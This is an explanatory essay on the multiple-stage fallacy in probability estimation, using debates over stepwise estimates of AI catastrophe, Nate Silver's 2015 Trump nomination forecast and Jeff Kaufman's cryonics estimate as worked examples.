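# The multiple-stage fallacy and step-by-step estimates of AI catastrophe

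## Estimating a catastrophe's probability stage by stage

A stepwise estimate assigns a probability to an event that has never happened. The estimator lists the stages that must all occur for the outcome to happen in the way described, gives each stage a probability assuming the earlier ones have occurred, and multiplies the probabilities together. Several writers have used this method to estimate how likely advanced artificial intelligence is to kill or permanently disempower humanity. Critics, most of whom think such a catastrophe is likely, argue that the method produces estimates that are too low. They call the error the multiple-stage fallacy.

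Two people can work from the same list and still disagree over whether to trust the product. In 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book whose title is its thesis about superintelligent AI. The philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog, in *Against If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies*, answered with five things that would all have to happen first:

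- someone builds superintelligent agents (90%);
- ordinary training fails to align them, that is, to make them safely pursue what people want (30%);
- better alignment methods fail too (30%);
- nobody shuts the systems down after a near miss (40%);
- the systems prove able to kill or disempower everyone (80%).

The product is 2.6%. Max Harms, a researcher at the same institute as Yudkowsky and Soares, checked with the blogger that he had understood the five stages, went through them one by one, and rejected the answer. He disputed several of the numbers and objected to the procedure, although he grants that reasoning in stages is sometimes good.

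### Conditional probability and the chain rule

A conditional probability is the probability of one event on the assumption that another has happened. Formally, P(A given B) = P(A and B) / P(B), provided P(B) is above zero. Huang illustrates this with two dice in the university lecture notes *Conditional Probabilities, Independence, Bayes Rule*. The chance of rolling a double is 6 in 36, or one in six. Suppose you learn that the total is ten or more. Only six of the 36 rolls fit, and two of them are doubles, so the chance of a double is now one in three.

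Multiply both sides of the definition by P(B), swap the letters, and you have P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A). Watkins, in *Conditional Probability and Independence*, repeats the step to reach the chain rule for three events:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

Longer lists work the same way, with each new factor conditional on everything before it.

Suppose it rains on three days in ten in some town, so the chance of a wet Monday is 0.3. Wet days tend to cluster, so the chance of a wet Tuesday after a wet Monday is 0.6, and the chance of a wet Wednesday after two wet days is 0.7. The probability that all three days are wet is 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.126, or about one in eight. Someone who ignored this dependence and used 0.3 for each day would get 0.027, which is too low by a factor of nearly five.

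How much this mistake changes the estimate depends on how strongly the events are related. Huang calculates the chance that five cards from a shuffled pack include no hearts. The first card has a 39 in 52 chance of not being a heart, the fifth (after four non-hearts) has a 35 in 48 chance, and the product of all five chances is 22%. Using 39/52 for every card gives 24%, which is only slightly too high. Much of the disagreement about AI estimates is over whether the stages of a catastrophe are weakly related, like the cards, or strongly related, like the rain.

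The chain rule does not require the events to be independent. If each stage's probability is conditional on the earlier stages having occurred, multiplying the probabilities is correct however strongly the stages are linked. Bentham's Bulldog had stated that he estimated each number in his review on the assumption that the earlier safeguards had failed. A commenter asked why he combined the stages as if they were independent, when errors in the separate judgments would surely be correlated. The commenter could fairly ask instead whether he really took the earlier failures into account when choosing the numbers.

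### How fast products shrink

Even high probabilities multiply down quickly. Five stages at 90% each give 59%, and five at 80% give 33%. With more stages the fall is steeper:

| Probability at each stage | 5 stages | 10 stages | 20 stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 80% | 33% | 11% | 1% |
| 50% | 3% | 0.1% | 0.0001% |

Working back from the final probability in the table shows how confident a person must be at each stage to think the whole sequence likely. Anyone who believes a ten-stage outcome is 90% probable has to average about 99% per stage, which many careful people would hesitate to assign to even one stage. Small errors also compound. If the right number for each of five stages is 90% and a cautious estimator writes 80%, no single estimate looks badly wrong, but the final probability comes out at about 33% instead of 59%.

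Multiplying stages together lowers the probability of whatever outcome the list describes, good or bad. Harms, who is himself very pessimistic about AI, gives a deliberately silly calculation as an example of how not to reason: humanity must survive superintelligence every year for a century, and 99% seems a reasonable guess for any one year, so AI has a 63% chance of killing everyone.

### The rule, the list and the numbers

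An argument about a stepwise estimate can be about three different things, and people often run them together.

The chain rule is a mathematical identity, so no fact about AI could make it false. If each conditional probability is written as a fraction, every denominator cancels against the numerator before it, leaving the probability that all the events occur. A critic who appears to deny the rule almost certainly means something else.

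Whether the listed stages cover the outcome is a separate, empirical question. The product is the probability that every stage on the list occurs. It equals the probability of catastrophe only if completing the list guarantees catastrophe and nothing else could cause it. If the list omits other routes, the product is too low even if every number in it is right. EA Forum's *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* calls a model "conjunctive" if several conditions must hold together and "disjunctive" if any one of several would be enough. It describes both as simplifications, since a real disaster could result either from two conditions together or from a different one alone.

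Most of the serious criticism of stepwise estimates concerns the probabilities assigned to the stages, and whether people can supply them. Probability theory is little help in choosing these numbers. The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman write in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983) that, outside random sampling, the theory "merely imposes constraints on the relations" among the probabilities of uncertain events. It can show that three judgments are inconsistent with a fourth, but not which of the four to change, and four consistent judgments may all be badly wrong.

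### Existential catastrophe and P(doom)

Stage-by-stage estimates usually concern an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of most of humanity's prospects. The philosopher Toby Ord defined it as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, which gives a six-premise estimate, Carlsmith (2021) loosely follows Ord and counts any event that drastically reduces the value of the futures civilisation could realistically reach. Everyone could survive such an event. Carlsmith thinks a world where people live in comfort but have lost all say over their future, permanently and against their will, would very probably qualify.

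"P(doom)" is the informal name for a person's probability that AI will cause such a catastrophe. Bentham's Bulldog mentions about 10% for Ord, 20% for the researcher Carl Shulman and a third for the forecaster Eli Lifland, against his own 2.6%. But people who quote a P(doom) often don't specify what counts as doom, by what date, or on what assumptions, and ranking the figures makes little sense without first matching their terms. The 2.6% covers only misaligned AI, and Bentham's Bulldog puts the chance that AI leads to extinction or disempowerment in other ways, such as deliberate misuse, at about 8%. When Harms asked about the deadline for his first stage, he replied that he meant any time until the very distant future, whereas Carlsmith's estimate stops at 2070.

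Harms detests the habit of quoting a P(doom). One of his reasons is that one person may give a low number because they expect governments to ban the technology, while another gives the same number because they expect the technology to be safe. The two would presumably disagree about whether a ban is needed.

### Why people estimate in stages

Forecasters can't estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe from past frequencies, as insurers do for house fires, because there is no record of civilisations that built machines smarter than themselves. They can judge the probability of the whole outcome, judge the probabilities of its parts separately, or give no number.

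Carlsmith rejects the last option because a phrase like "significant risk" conveys too little. He gives numbers to communicate his best guesses and make disagreement productive, but asks readers to hold them very lightly. His premises also divide the problem according to his own main uncertainties. To those who would rather judge the conclusion directly, he replies that a single judgment, or an argument compressed into very few premises, can hide how many separate things the conclusion requires. He adds that a bias in one method of estimation does not show that another method is better. This seems right, so critics who reject the product of the stage probabilities still need another way to estimate the probability of catastrophe.

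The dispute over Yudkowsky and Soares's book illustrates how estimating each stage can show where people disagree, which their overall estimates alone cannot. Bentham's Bulldog thinks there is a 70% chance that ordinary training will avoid catastrophic misalignment, and he takes Yudkowsky and Soares to put that chance at about zero. This is a large difference on a subject that people can investigate, but it explains only part of the gap. If the chance of failure at this stage is raised from 30% to 100%, his overall estimate of catastrophe rises from 2.6% to 8.6%, still far below their conclusion that it is nearly certain. The two sides must therefore disagree about at least one other stage, unless the list of stages is itself flawed.

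### Calibration

Even when a probability isn't based on a frequency, it can be judged partly by whether the person who states it is calibrated. *Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976) defines a person as calibrated if, over the long run, the proportion of true statements among those they assign a given probability equals that probability. For example, 80% of the statements you call 80% likely should turn out to be true. You are overconfident if only 70% are true, and underconfident if 95% are.

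The words "over the long run" are important here. Lichtenstein and colleagues point out that a single false statement does not invalidate the probability of 0.7 someone gave it, but that something is wrong if they give 0.7 to 10,000 independent statements and only 25 are true. An AI catastrophe is a single event. If one forecaster gives it a 5% chance by 2070, another gives it 20%, and it doesn't happen by then, the first will have put 95% on that result and the second 80%. The evidence would therefore favour the first by only about 1.2 to 1. If the catastrophe did happen, the evidence would favour the second by four to one, though there might be no survivors to compare the forecasts.

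Forecasters can still build a record on other questions, and the research on such records is mixed. Lichtenstein and colleagues found in their review that weather forecasters, who typically had years of practice stating probabilities, were quite well calibrated, while most other groups were overconfident. People who know about this tendency may overcorrect. In *How Well Do Probability Experts Assess Probabilities?*, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) gave 500 general-knowledge questions to eight people who had read the research on overconfidence, including themselves. The eight answered 75% correctly but gave their answers an average probability of only 68%. Twelve untrained people were overconfident, answering 68% correctly with an average probability of 74%.

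A seven-point gap is small on one question, but over five stages it makes the difference between 24% and 15%. Eight people's answers to almanac questions are weak evidence about forecasts of AI, and the same experiment showed that over- and underconfidence vary with question difficulty. Still, the result gives some reason to suspect that people who have learned to fear overconfidence will lower their estimates, and that in a stepwise estimate they will do so at every stage.

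### The conjunction fallacy

People commit the conjunction fallacy when they judge two things together to be more probable than one of them alone. The combination can't be more probable, because every case of both is also a case of each. Tversky and Kahneman gave 142 students a description of a woman named Linda, a philosophy graduate concerned with social justice, and 85% thought she was more likely to be a bank teller active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller.

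A detailed story can seem more likely than it should, and multiplying the probabilities of its parts seems to correct for this. In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, Yudkowsky warns against overdoing the correction. He first called the error the "Conjunction Fallacy Fallacy". Someone commits it by breaking an arbitrary event into apparent stages, cautioning everyone about the conjunction fallacy, and so making the event look very improbable. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, a later encyclopedia-style entry, adds that such arguments may sound more persuasive to readers who have learned about the conjunction fallacy.

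The two warnings are compatible, and Bentham's Bulldog accepts both. The logic behind the older one still applies to critics of his estimate, because a product of probabilities can't exceed its smallest factor. Anyone who accepts his list of stages and his 30% for the failure of ordinary training can't put the whole sequence above 30%, however much they distrust his other numbers. To get a higher figure, they must dispute that 30% or find another route to the outcome. Yudkowsky introduced the charge of the multiple-stage fallacy with a forecast of Donald Trump's chances of winning the 2016 Republican presidential nomination.

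## Nate Silver's six-stage estimate of Trump's nomination chances

The forecaster was Nate Silver, a statistician who then ran the website FiveThirtyEight and had correctly called every state in the 2012 presidential election. On 6 August 2015, the day of the first Republican debate, he published "Donald Trump's Six Stages of Doom". Trump was leading the polls. Silver named six stages he would have to survive to become the nominee:

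1. free-for-all, the crowded early campaign;
2. heightened scrutiny, when voters start to examine the candidates closely;
3. Iowa and New Hampshire, the first two states to vote;
4. winnowing, as weaker candidates drop out;
5. delegate accumulation, the contest for convention votes in the remaining states;
6. endgame, when party leaders might make a last attempt to stop him.

In a passage reproduced in Hot Air's *Donald Trump's six stages of doom* (2015), Silver explained that he gave Trump "a 50 percent chance of surviving" each of the six stages, which works out to one chance in 64, or about 1.6%. If Trump got far, Silver expected the party to go to extraordinary lengths to avoid nominating him. Parties want nominees who are electable and will carry out the party's agenda, and Silver thought Trump was about the worst candidate imaginable on both counts. Independents disliked Trump, and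 he had once supported abortion rights and universal health care.

The statistician Peter Bruce objects in Scientific American's *Are Statistics Still Useful in Politics?* that the choice of six stages was arbitrary. At 50% each, four stages would have given Trump a 6% chance and seven would have given him 0.8%.

Silver's later estimates rose slowly. By his own account, quoted in Kiwiblog's *How 538 got Trump wrong* (2016), he gave Trump a 5% chance in September, 6% in November, about 7% in early December and 12 or 13% in early January. By January he had evidently stopped assigning 50% to each stage, since Iowa had not yet voted and at least four stages remained, which at 50% each would give only about 6%.

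Bettors were also sceptical, but much less so. The Washington Times (2015) reported on the day of Silver's article that the bookmaker Bovada offered 7 to 1 on Trump, which implies a 12.5% chance. Bookmakers build in a profit, and the implied probabilities for Bovada's seven leading candidates alone add up to 112%, so a fairer estimate is 11% at most. In September the prediction market Pivit had Trump at 20%, according to WTVR's *Why gamblers are betting against a Donald Trump White House* (2015). By mid-January he was the favourite on the betting exchange Betfair at 34%, according to The Week's *Donald Trump is now the betting markets' favorite*. His last serious rival, Ted Cruz, withdrew in early May 2016, and Trump won the nomination.

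### Whether 2% was too low

Critics of this forecast make two complaints, and evidence for one may not support the other. The simpler one is that the starting figure of 2% was too low.

Trump's victory is modest evidence that Silver's 2% was too low. A forecast of 11%, roughly what Bovada's odds implied, gave the outcome 5.5 times as much probability, so the result favours that forecast by 5.5 to 1. Someone who had trusted the two forecasts equally should now be about 85% confident in the higher one. Someone who had trusted Silver's figure ten times as much should still prefer it, but only by nearly two to one. His low figures from September to January don't count as additional misses, because they all concern the same nomination.

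People also remember this forecast because it failed. A forecaster who gives each of fifty unrelated events a 2% chance should expect one of them to happen, and critics will write about that one.

A better argument against the 2% would hold even if Trump had lost. Bar-Yam and Bar-Yam (2016), in *A lesson in the errors of statistical thinking*, point out that all 17 original candidates faced some version of the same six stages. If each had a 50% chance at every stage, each would have about a 2% chance of being nominated, and their chances would add up to only 27%. Yet the party was almost certain to nominate one of them. If the candidates were equally strong, each would need about a 62% chance at every stage for the total to reach 100%.

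This shows that 50%, though it looks neutral, was a pessimistic number for a candidate in that field, and Silver needed good reasons to apply it to Trump, who was leading the polls. Silver was not necessarily inconsistent, since he thought Trump was weaker than the others and could have given them better odds.

### The chance left after four stages

Yudkowsky's other complaint was about the conditional probabilities. If Trump had a 50% chance at each stage, then after passing four he should have had a 25% chance of passing the last two. In March 2016, Yudkowsky judged that Trump had passed four stages and noted that prediction markets gave Trump a 74% chance of the nomination. He allowed that a low estimate the previous August might have been reasonable, but argued that Silver had failed to imagine how differently he would see Trump after four successes.

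Bruce says that Silver wrongly assumed the stages were independent. Silver's wording leaves this unclear. A candidate can only "survive" a stage he has reached, which suggests that each 50% was conditional on success in the earlier stages. If so, multiplying was valid, and Silver believed that Trump would have a 25% chance of winning the nomination after passing four stages. If he instead estimated each stage without assuming that Trump had passed the earlier ones, multiplying was valid only if the stages were independent.

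Bar-Yam and Bar-Yam expect the later probabilities to rise because the qualities that win one stage help to win others, and because winning creates momentum. If these effects are strong enough, a 2% chance at the outset is compatible with a 74% chance after four stages, so the 2% could have been right even if the 25% was badly wrong. The first four stages would then have to be harder than Silver supposed, with about a 38% chance of passing each, and the last two much easier.

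But the market price is an imperfect test of the 25%. Besides knowing that Trump had passed four stages, bettors in March knew his delegate count, the party's rules and which opponents he still faced. Rothschild (2016), in *The prediction markets were right about Tuesday’s primaries*, noted that Cruz and John Kasich were splitting the vote against him. In August, Silver would have had to average over every way Trump might get that far, including those in which he barely survived and faced one strong rival.

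An average of 25% can include some situations in which the chance is 74%, but only so many. If more than about a third of the possible ways of passing four stages (25 divided by 74) had left Trump with a chance that high, the average would have exceeded 25% even if his chance in all the others was zero. The same calculation gives a different limit for each market price:

| Date in 2016 | Market | Trump's chance | Largest share of cases this good, if 25% was right |
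|---|---|---|---|
| 15 March, morning | PredictWise | 74% | 34% |
| 15 March, night | PredictWise | 80% | 31% |
| 25 March | PredictIt | 67% | 37% |
| 1 April | Betfair | 56% | 45% |
| 1 April | PredictIt | 44% | 57% |

The PredictWise prices, which combine several markets, come from Rothschild. The PredictIt prices come from *Trump's probability of winning nomination drops* (Athavaley, 2016), and the Betfair price comes from *Trump Has to Win on First Ballot* (Political Wire, 2016).

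To defend the 25% against the mid-March prices, Silver would have to say that Trump was then in an unusually strong position even for someone who had survived four stages. This seems doubtful, because Trump had lost Iowa to Cruz and had just lost Ohio to Kasich. HuffPost, citing FiveThirtyEight, also reported in early April that he had been running 6% behind the delegate count he needed even before he lost Wisconsin. The 25% was probably too low, but it is hard to say by how much, because PredictIt had Trump at 44% two weeks later, when he had passed the same four stages.

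Betfair's prices may also have been wrong. On 1 April its bettors gave a 63% chance that the convention would need more than one ballot, which left Trump at most a 37% chance of winning on the first. Their 56% for Trump overall therefore implied that he had at least a 30% chance of winning if the convention went past the first ballot. Silver thought this unlikely, since delegates who had to vote for Trump on the first ballot could later abandon him. If Trump's chance in a multi-ballot convention was 10%, his overall chance was at most 43%.

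The 80% price that Rothschild reported after the 15 March primaries has a related problem. It combines a 64% chance of a first-ballot victory with a 16% chance that Trump would fall short of a majority of delegates but win at a contested convention. If falling short counts as failing the fifth stage, the number to compare with Silver's 25% is 64%, which is still much higher.

### Silver's review and Wang's reply

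On 18 May 2016 Silver published a review called "How I Acted Like a Pundit and Screwed Up on Donald Trump". He wrote that the early Trump figures, unlike nearly all of FiveThirtyEight's other forecasts, came from no statistical model and were "subjective odds", or educated guesses. In passages quoted in Old Hickory's Weblog's *Nate Silver and predicting Trump* (2016), he also says that he anchored on his first forecast, interpreted evidence selectively and was slow to change his mind. Morris (2016) explains in *The One Huuuuuge Thing Donald Trump Taught Nate Silver About Big Data* that Silver had little data for a model, because the present nomination system dates only from 1972 and the records are patchy. Morris suspects that a model built on so little history might not have done much better.

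During the previous Republican contest, Silver had criticised experts for being too sure that the businessman Herman Cain would lose, and Cain dropped out a month later. According to Business Insider's *NATE SILVER*, Silver believed he had "over-learned" from this and become an overconfident expert himself. He warned readers against making the opposite mistake with the next candidate who resembled Trump.

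Silver concluded that 2% or 5% had been too low, but that 10% or 15% would have been "entirely appropriate", as quoted in MetaFilter's *We didn't just get unlucky* (2016). In *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened* (2016), the neuroscientist Sam Wang, who ran a rival forecasting site at Princeton, agreed that the lack of a model was a fault, but argued that any starting probability for such an unusual candidate is partly a matter of taste. He wrote that a revised figure of 10 to 12% created "the appearance of rigor, but not the substance". In his view, it was high enough to reduce the embarrassment and low enough to stay credible, and he doubted that Silver would have revised anything if Trump had lost.

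The way Silver derived the new figure supports Wang's point about taste. One of Wang's readers explained that Silver had counted six or eight earlier candidates comparable to Trump, all of whom lost, and combined this record with a uniform prior, which treats every possible success rate as equally likely beforehand. This amounts to adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. Eight real failures give one success in ten trials, or 10%, and six give one in eight, or 12.5%.

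The reader objected that with about 16 candidates in the race, Silver could as easily have started from one in 16. Adding one imaginary success and 15 imaginary failures to the eight real failures gives an estimate of one in 24, or about 4%. The same history therefore supports either 4% or 10%, depending on the starting assumption. The estimate also depends on which past candidates are judged similar to Trump.

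Wang reasonably suspects hindsight, but the higher figure has some support from before the result. Bovada's odds implied about 11% on the day Silver published his 2% estimate.

### The stages and the theory behind them

Silver might have dismissed Trump even without a list of stages. Like many commentators, he relied on *The Party Decides*, a 2008 book by the political scientist Marty Cohen and colleagues, which argues that party insiders effectively choose presidential nominees before the public votes. In *19 Things We Learned from the 2016 Election*, Gelman and Azari (2017) think the book's prestige was one reason that Silver and others wrote Trump off so quickly. They add that most social scientists, themselves included, were tempted to do the same. Probably few of these people reached their view by multiplying six 50% probabilities.

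Silver's distrust of the polls also led him to weak arguments unrelated to the stages. In an interview that WNYC Studios first broadcast in December 2015, he reasoned that Trump had the support of about 25% of Republicans, who made up about 25% of the public, so his real support was only 6 to 8%. He said that about as many people had told pollsters the moon landings were faked. But the same adjustment shrinks every Republican candidate's support by the same proportion, so it gives no reason to think that Trump would lose to any of them.

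To help separate the two causes, we can replace Silver's combined 25% for the last two stages with the 74% from March and keep his 50% for each of the first four. The overall forecast then rises from 1.6% to only 4.6%. To reach 11%, he would also have needed about 62% at each of the first four stages. This doesn't fully separate the causes, because he may have updated too little within those four stages as well. Still, much of the shortfall came from his low estimate of Trump's chances in the early campaign, when the main evidence against that estimate was Trump's lead in the polls.

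The stages probably explain why Silver's initial figure was so far below those of other sceptics. Bettors at Bovada also expected Trump's lead to fade, but the odds there still implied a probability several times Silver's. Someone who trusted *The Party Decides* might have said 5% or 10%, but seems less likely to have reached 2% without halving the probability six times. Silver may, however, have trusted the book's theory more than the bettors did.

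It was also not obvious in August 2015 that Silver should have believed the polls. Wang (2016), in *Did data journalism lose*, says that Trump might still have been a "flash in the pan" that July, and that observers could have recognised him as a serious contender at some point between then and January. In January 2016, Wang (2016), in *Thoughts on Faulty Priors*, called the nomination probable and argued that commitment to the party-elite theory had made it hard for analysts to accept what voters were telling pollsters. Later that year, Wang relied on polls and gave Hillary Clinton a 99% chance of beating Trump in the general election. Gelman and Azari attribute that mistake to his failure to allow for errors that many pollsters might share.

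## What the multiple-stage fallacy charge says

Yudkowsky published the charge of a "multiple-stage fallacy" on Facebook in March 2016. He had earlier called it the "Conjunction Fallacy Fallacy", but dropped that name after a reader pointed out a problem with it. His definition covers any step-by-step estimate that ends in a low probability.

This definition describes a procedure and a result but doesn't mention a mistake. Someone who treats ten coin tosses as ten stages and works out that the chance of ten heads is 1 in 1,024 has done everything in it, and is right. What goes wrong in the bad cases has to come from the three problems that Yudkowsky lists next:

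1. People multiply unconditional probabilities, when each later stage should assume that every earlier one has happened. Even people who know this update too little, because imagining a string of successes changes their minds less than seeing it would.
2. People neglect other routes. If there is more than one way to reach a stage, the outcome may not need everything on the list.
3. People tend to give probabilities near the middle of the scale, so a long enough list can make anything look improbable. A motivated sceptic will be tempted to add stages.

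Neglecting other routes is a fault in the list, and the other two problems are faults in the numbers.

It can be hard to tell which problem an estimate has. Yudkowsky thought omitted routes hadn't mattered much in Silver's forecast, but the later Arbital entry uses the forecast as an example of them, because Trump won enough delegates in the fifth stage to avoid a convention fight in the sixth. Silver could have allowed for this by giving the sixth stage a high conditional probability, since a candidate who arrives at the convention with a majority passes that stage easily. The same error can therefore count as an omitted route or as a failure to update, depending on how the stage is worded.

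### How middling guesses shrink the product

If each stage is assigned a 50% probability, the probability of passing all n stages is 1 in 2^n, so each added stage halves the estimate. The calculation is the same for any outcome, including a Trump nomination.

This is a mistake only if the estimator keeps writing 50% however finely the event is divided. Suppose the correct probability for a stage is 50%. If someone splits it into two equally likely parts that must both happen, each should get about 71%. With ten such parts, each should get about 93%. An estimator who writes 50% for all ten gets 1 in 1,024 for the whole stage instead of 1 in 2.

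Yudkowsky adds that this works even if readers supply the numbers themselves. Whoever writes the list can then get a low answer without choosing any of the probabilities. Even if a reader gives every stage a 90% chance, the product falls below 1% by the 44th stage.

He thought people who had read about overconfidence were especially at risk. He suggested that to match the 74% chance prediction markets gave Trump of winning the nomination in March 2016, a forecaster would need something like 90% for winning enough delegates and 80% for then winning the convention. Without a market price to point to, the forecaster would have sounded overconfident. Arbital swaps the two figures, which gives the same product.

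### Three avoidable mistakes, or a method to avoid

Yudkowsky's post makes two claims of very different strength. The weaker claim is that stepwise estimates often contain these three mistakes, which a careful person could avoid. He tells readers which probabilities to multiply, which would be odd advice if he thought nobody should use the procedure. He also limits his criticism of Silver to "the specific logic" of the forecast, and he splits the 74% into two conditional probabilities, although he works backwards from a known total.

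The strong claim is that people shouldn't estimate this way at all. "From beginning to end, I've never used this style of reasoning," he writes near the end of the post, and he advises readers not to either. In the Arbital version he adds that even Silver couldn't get away with it and calls it "a doomed methodology". Yet the same entry introduces the fallacy as "purported" and the problem with it as "alleged", which leaves open whether there is a fallacy at all.

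Yudkowsky argues for the strong claim at more length in *Hero Licensing* (2017), a dialogue about whether he could have predicted the success of his own Harry Potter fan fiction. A sceptic named Pat estimates four factors at 80%, 50%, 25% and 50%, and gets 5%. A character with Yudkowsky's name objects that the factors depend on one another. Pat offers to ask for conditional probabilities instead, and the character replies that Pat would have picked the same numbers, because people choose whatever low figure sounds reasonable. He calls the exercise "a rhetorical trick", and says he has never seen an informal breakdown of this kind in which the conclusion needed every premise. The dialogue also rejects repairing the method by raising the numbers.

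Someone can accept all three problems on Yudkowsky's list and still reject the strong claim, which requires evidence that people can't avoid the mistakes even when they try, or that some other method does better. The 2016 post has two examples, and *Hero Licensing* relies mostly on Yudkowsky's own experience. That isn't much evidence for abandoning a method. The post's second example is relevant to the strong claim, though, because its author had tried to avoid the mistakes. One of the post's first readers complained that the name "multiple-stage fallacy" blurs the two claims.

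### Jeff Kaufman's cryonics estimate

That example was the blogger Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics would work for him. Cryonics companies freeze people after death in the hope that future technology can revive them. In *Breaking Down Cryonics Probabilities* (2011), Kaufman listed everything he could think of that might go wrong, from bungled paperwork to a future in which nobody wants to revive him. He expected that if he were revived, it would probably be as a computer simulation of his scanned brain.

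The copy he posted on the discussion site LessWrong, *How Likely Is Cryonics To Work*, includes his original numbers for 31 risks. Together they gave an 86% chance that something would go wrong in getting him frozen, 80% in keeping him frozen and 93% in reviving him, with another 5% for anything else. That left a 1 in 567 chance of success. He would have paid about $10,000 a year for guaranteed revival, and cryonics cost about $300 a year, so he needed a chance of at least 1 in 33 to sign up.

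Yudkowsky called this "absolutely ridiculous and egregious", and much worse than Silver's forecast. He wrote that it committed the first two errors at great length and invited the third as much as possible. Kaufman answered point by point in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016). He agreed that people can mislead themselves with the method, but denied that he had done so. He also defended the method as a general tool, partly because businesses use it to predict how many prospects will become customers.

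Yudkowsky was wrong to say that Kaufman's probabilities were unconditional. A footnote to the 2011 post explains that each number assumes none of the earlier problems has occurred. Kaufman wondered whether Yudkowsky had missed this because it was in a footnote, but the main list also makes it fairly clear. In the line about society falling apart, Kaufman reminds readers to assume that humanity has survived. He also put the risk that simulating him would be too expensive at only 5%, because he expected computers to be cheap if events got that far.

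Kaufman had deliberately left out other routes because he thought only one was at all likely. The chemicals that protect frozen tissue are toxic, so he thought the chance of reviving the body itself was below 0.1%. Readers suggested stranger possibilities, such as rebuilding him from a damaged brain plus electronic records and other people's memories. If his judgment of these routes was about right, omitting them made little difference to his estimate.

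Kaufman's estimate was more open to the objection that a problem at one stage can be overcome. A commenter pointed out in 2011 that a patient whose cryonics company had no room could still be preserved, since these companies have taken in each other's patients. Another company could also step in if Kaufman's chosen company failed while others survived, a risk he put at 30%. But removing both risks from his list raises his estimate only to 1 in 393. When he revised the list in *More Cryonics Probability Estimates* (2012), he asked for the chance that each problem occurs and also prevents revival, which allows for such rescues.

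### Middling guesses and motives

Yudkowsky's criticism of middling guesses is stronger. Kaufman's 2011 list has four separate lines for "other" problems, at 35%, 30%, 40% and 5%. Together they imply a 74% chance of failing for some reason he couldn't name. Kaufman later admitted this was a problem.

Only two of his 31 risks were at exactly 50%, however, and his final estimate implies an average chance of about 82% of getting past each risk. If that average were 89%, the overall chance of success would be 1 in 33 and he would sign up. Hardly anyone could say which average is closer to the truth, so a bias too small to notice on any one risk could have determined whether he signed up.

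For the 2012 version, Kaufman dropped the steps he thought very likely to succeed and most of the probability he had given to "other". Yudkowsky still called it a "bias-manipulating" trick, and said he could equally make cryonics sound almost certain to work by lumping the failures together and splitting up the ways to succeed. But Kaufman's estimate fell to about 1 in 1,500 even though his new list was shorter, at 24 questions. It fell mainly because a neuroscientist's comment had persuaded him that present methods of freezing probably destroy essential information. He now put that risk at 95%, compared with 50% in 2011. At 50%, the shorter list would have given about 1 in 150.

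Five other people answered the same 24 questions, and their overall chances of success were 1 in 2, 1 in 5, 1 in 9, 1 in 23 and 1 in 44. Answering 50% to every question would have given 1 in 17 million. The most optimistic person must have averaged about 98% per question. Kaufman noticed that people were comfortable giving tiny probabilities to unlikely problems, and that dropping most of the questions would hardly have changed the totals.

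So people can work through a long list of stages without arriving at a tiny probability. The sample is small and unusual, since the group had met through LessWrong and answered the questions aloud on a bus, and one of them thought that hearing each other's answers had made their estimates more similar. An estimate can also be far from 50% and still be too low.

The economist Robin Hanson's estimate, which Kaufman copied into his spreadsheet *Cryonics Probabilities*, is a clearer example of middling guesses. Hanson gave 80% to nine of his ten stages and 50% to the other, for an overall probability of 1 in 15. The nine include the survival of civilisation, the accuracy of brain scans and whether a simulated life would be worth living. It would be quite a coincidence if all nine were equally likely. Giving each of them 90% instead would have made the overall probability 1 in 5.

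Kaufman particularly resented the suggestion that he was a motivated sceptic. He said he had wanted cryonics to work, and that before he tried the calculation, two friends had mostly convinced him and he had set his threshold. Readers have only his word for the order of events, but the threshold comes from the price of cryonics and what he would pay for revival, so it's hard to see how he could have adjusted it to fit the result.

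A method can be biased even when the person using it is honest. Another of the 2011 commenters called Kaufman's a "strange kind of analysis that can only go downwards", and someone else added that if you can predict which way more detail will move your estimate, you have made a mistake. Adding new requirements can indeed never raise the estimate, but splitting an existing one into steps can. Someone who gave a stage 50% might look more closely, find that it consists of a 90% step and an 80% step, and raise it to 72%.

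### Thirty conditional updates

Kaufman conceded that it is very hard to imagine a series of successes and fully absorb what they would imply. He called this "a real downside" of the method and a reason to take its predictions less seriously.

A commenter on Yudkowsky's post illustrated this with Kaufman's cryonics estimate. Kaufman's numbers implied only about a 3% chance that he would be properly frozen and stay frozen. If that happened, a simple explanation would be that cryonics had become large and successful. People would then be more likely to develop the technology to read a frozen brain, and the commenter thought that nine of the ten revival risks should fall. Kaufman would have had to adjust about thirty numbers this way, taking into account everything that came before each one. The commenter doubted that he had managed it, but did not conclude that his answer was badly wrong.

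This is the best objection to Kaufman's estimate, but it overstates the task. The estimate is as low as 3% largely because of risks that reveal little about the future, such as uncooperative relatives or death from Alzheimer's disease. The seven storage risks, which include the collapse of society and the failure of every cryonics company, are more informative. Kaufman gave himself a 20% chance of getting past all seven, which needs less explaining than 3%.

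His numbers also allow a rough check on how much the objection matters. Suppose the earlier successes ought to have halved every revival risk, and suppose he had left out the "other" lines, which is generous to cryonics because something unlisted could always go wrong:

| Version of the 2011 estimate | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| As published | 1 in 567 |
| Without the four "other" lines | 1 in 147 |
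| With all ten revival risks halved | 1 in 127 |
| With both changes | 1 in 44 |
| Kaufman's threshold for signing up | 1 in 33 |

The two changes together raise the estimate about thirteenfold, and Kaufman still wouldn't sign up. But halving the remaining revival risks is only a guess. If the earlier successes should have cut those risks by two-thirds, the estimate becomes 1 in 31, and he should have signed up.

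## Whether people update enough on the earlier stages

Kaufman couldn't say how much each success should have raised his probabilities for later stages, because nobody knows how closely the fortunes of cryonics companies are tied to the technology for reading a frozen brain. In an invented example, we can specify that relationship exactly and calculate the error a forecaster makes by ignoring it.

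### One common factor

Suppose, for illustration, that a candidate has to pass six stages. There is a 20% chance that the candidate is strong. A strong candidate has a 90% chance of passing each stage, and any other candidate has a 40% chance. The candidate's strength is a common factor, an underlying condition that makes several stages likely or unlikely together.

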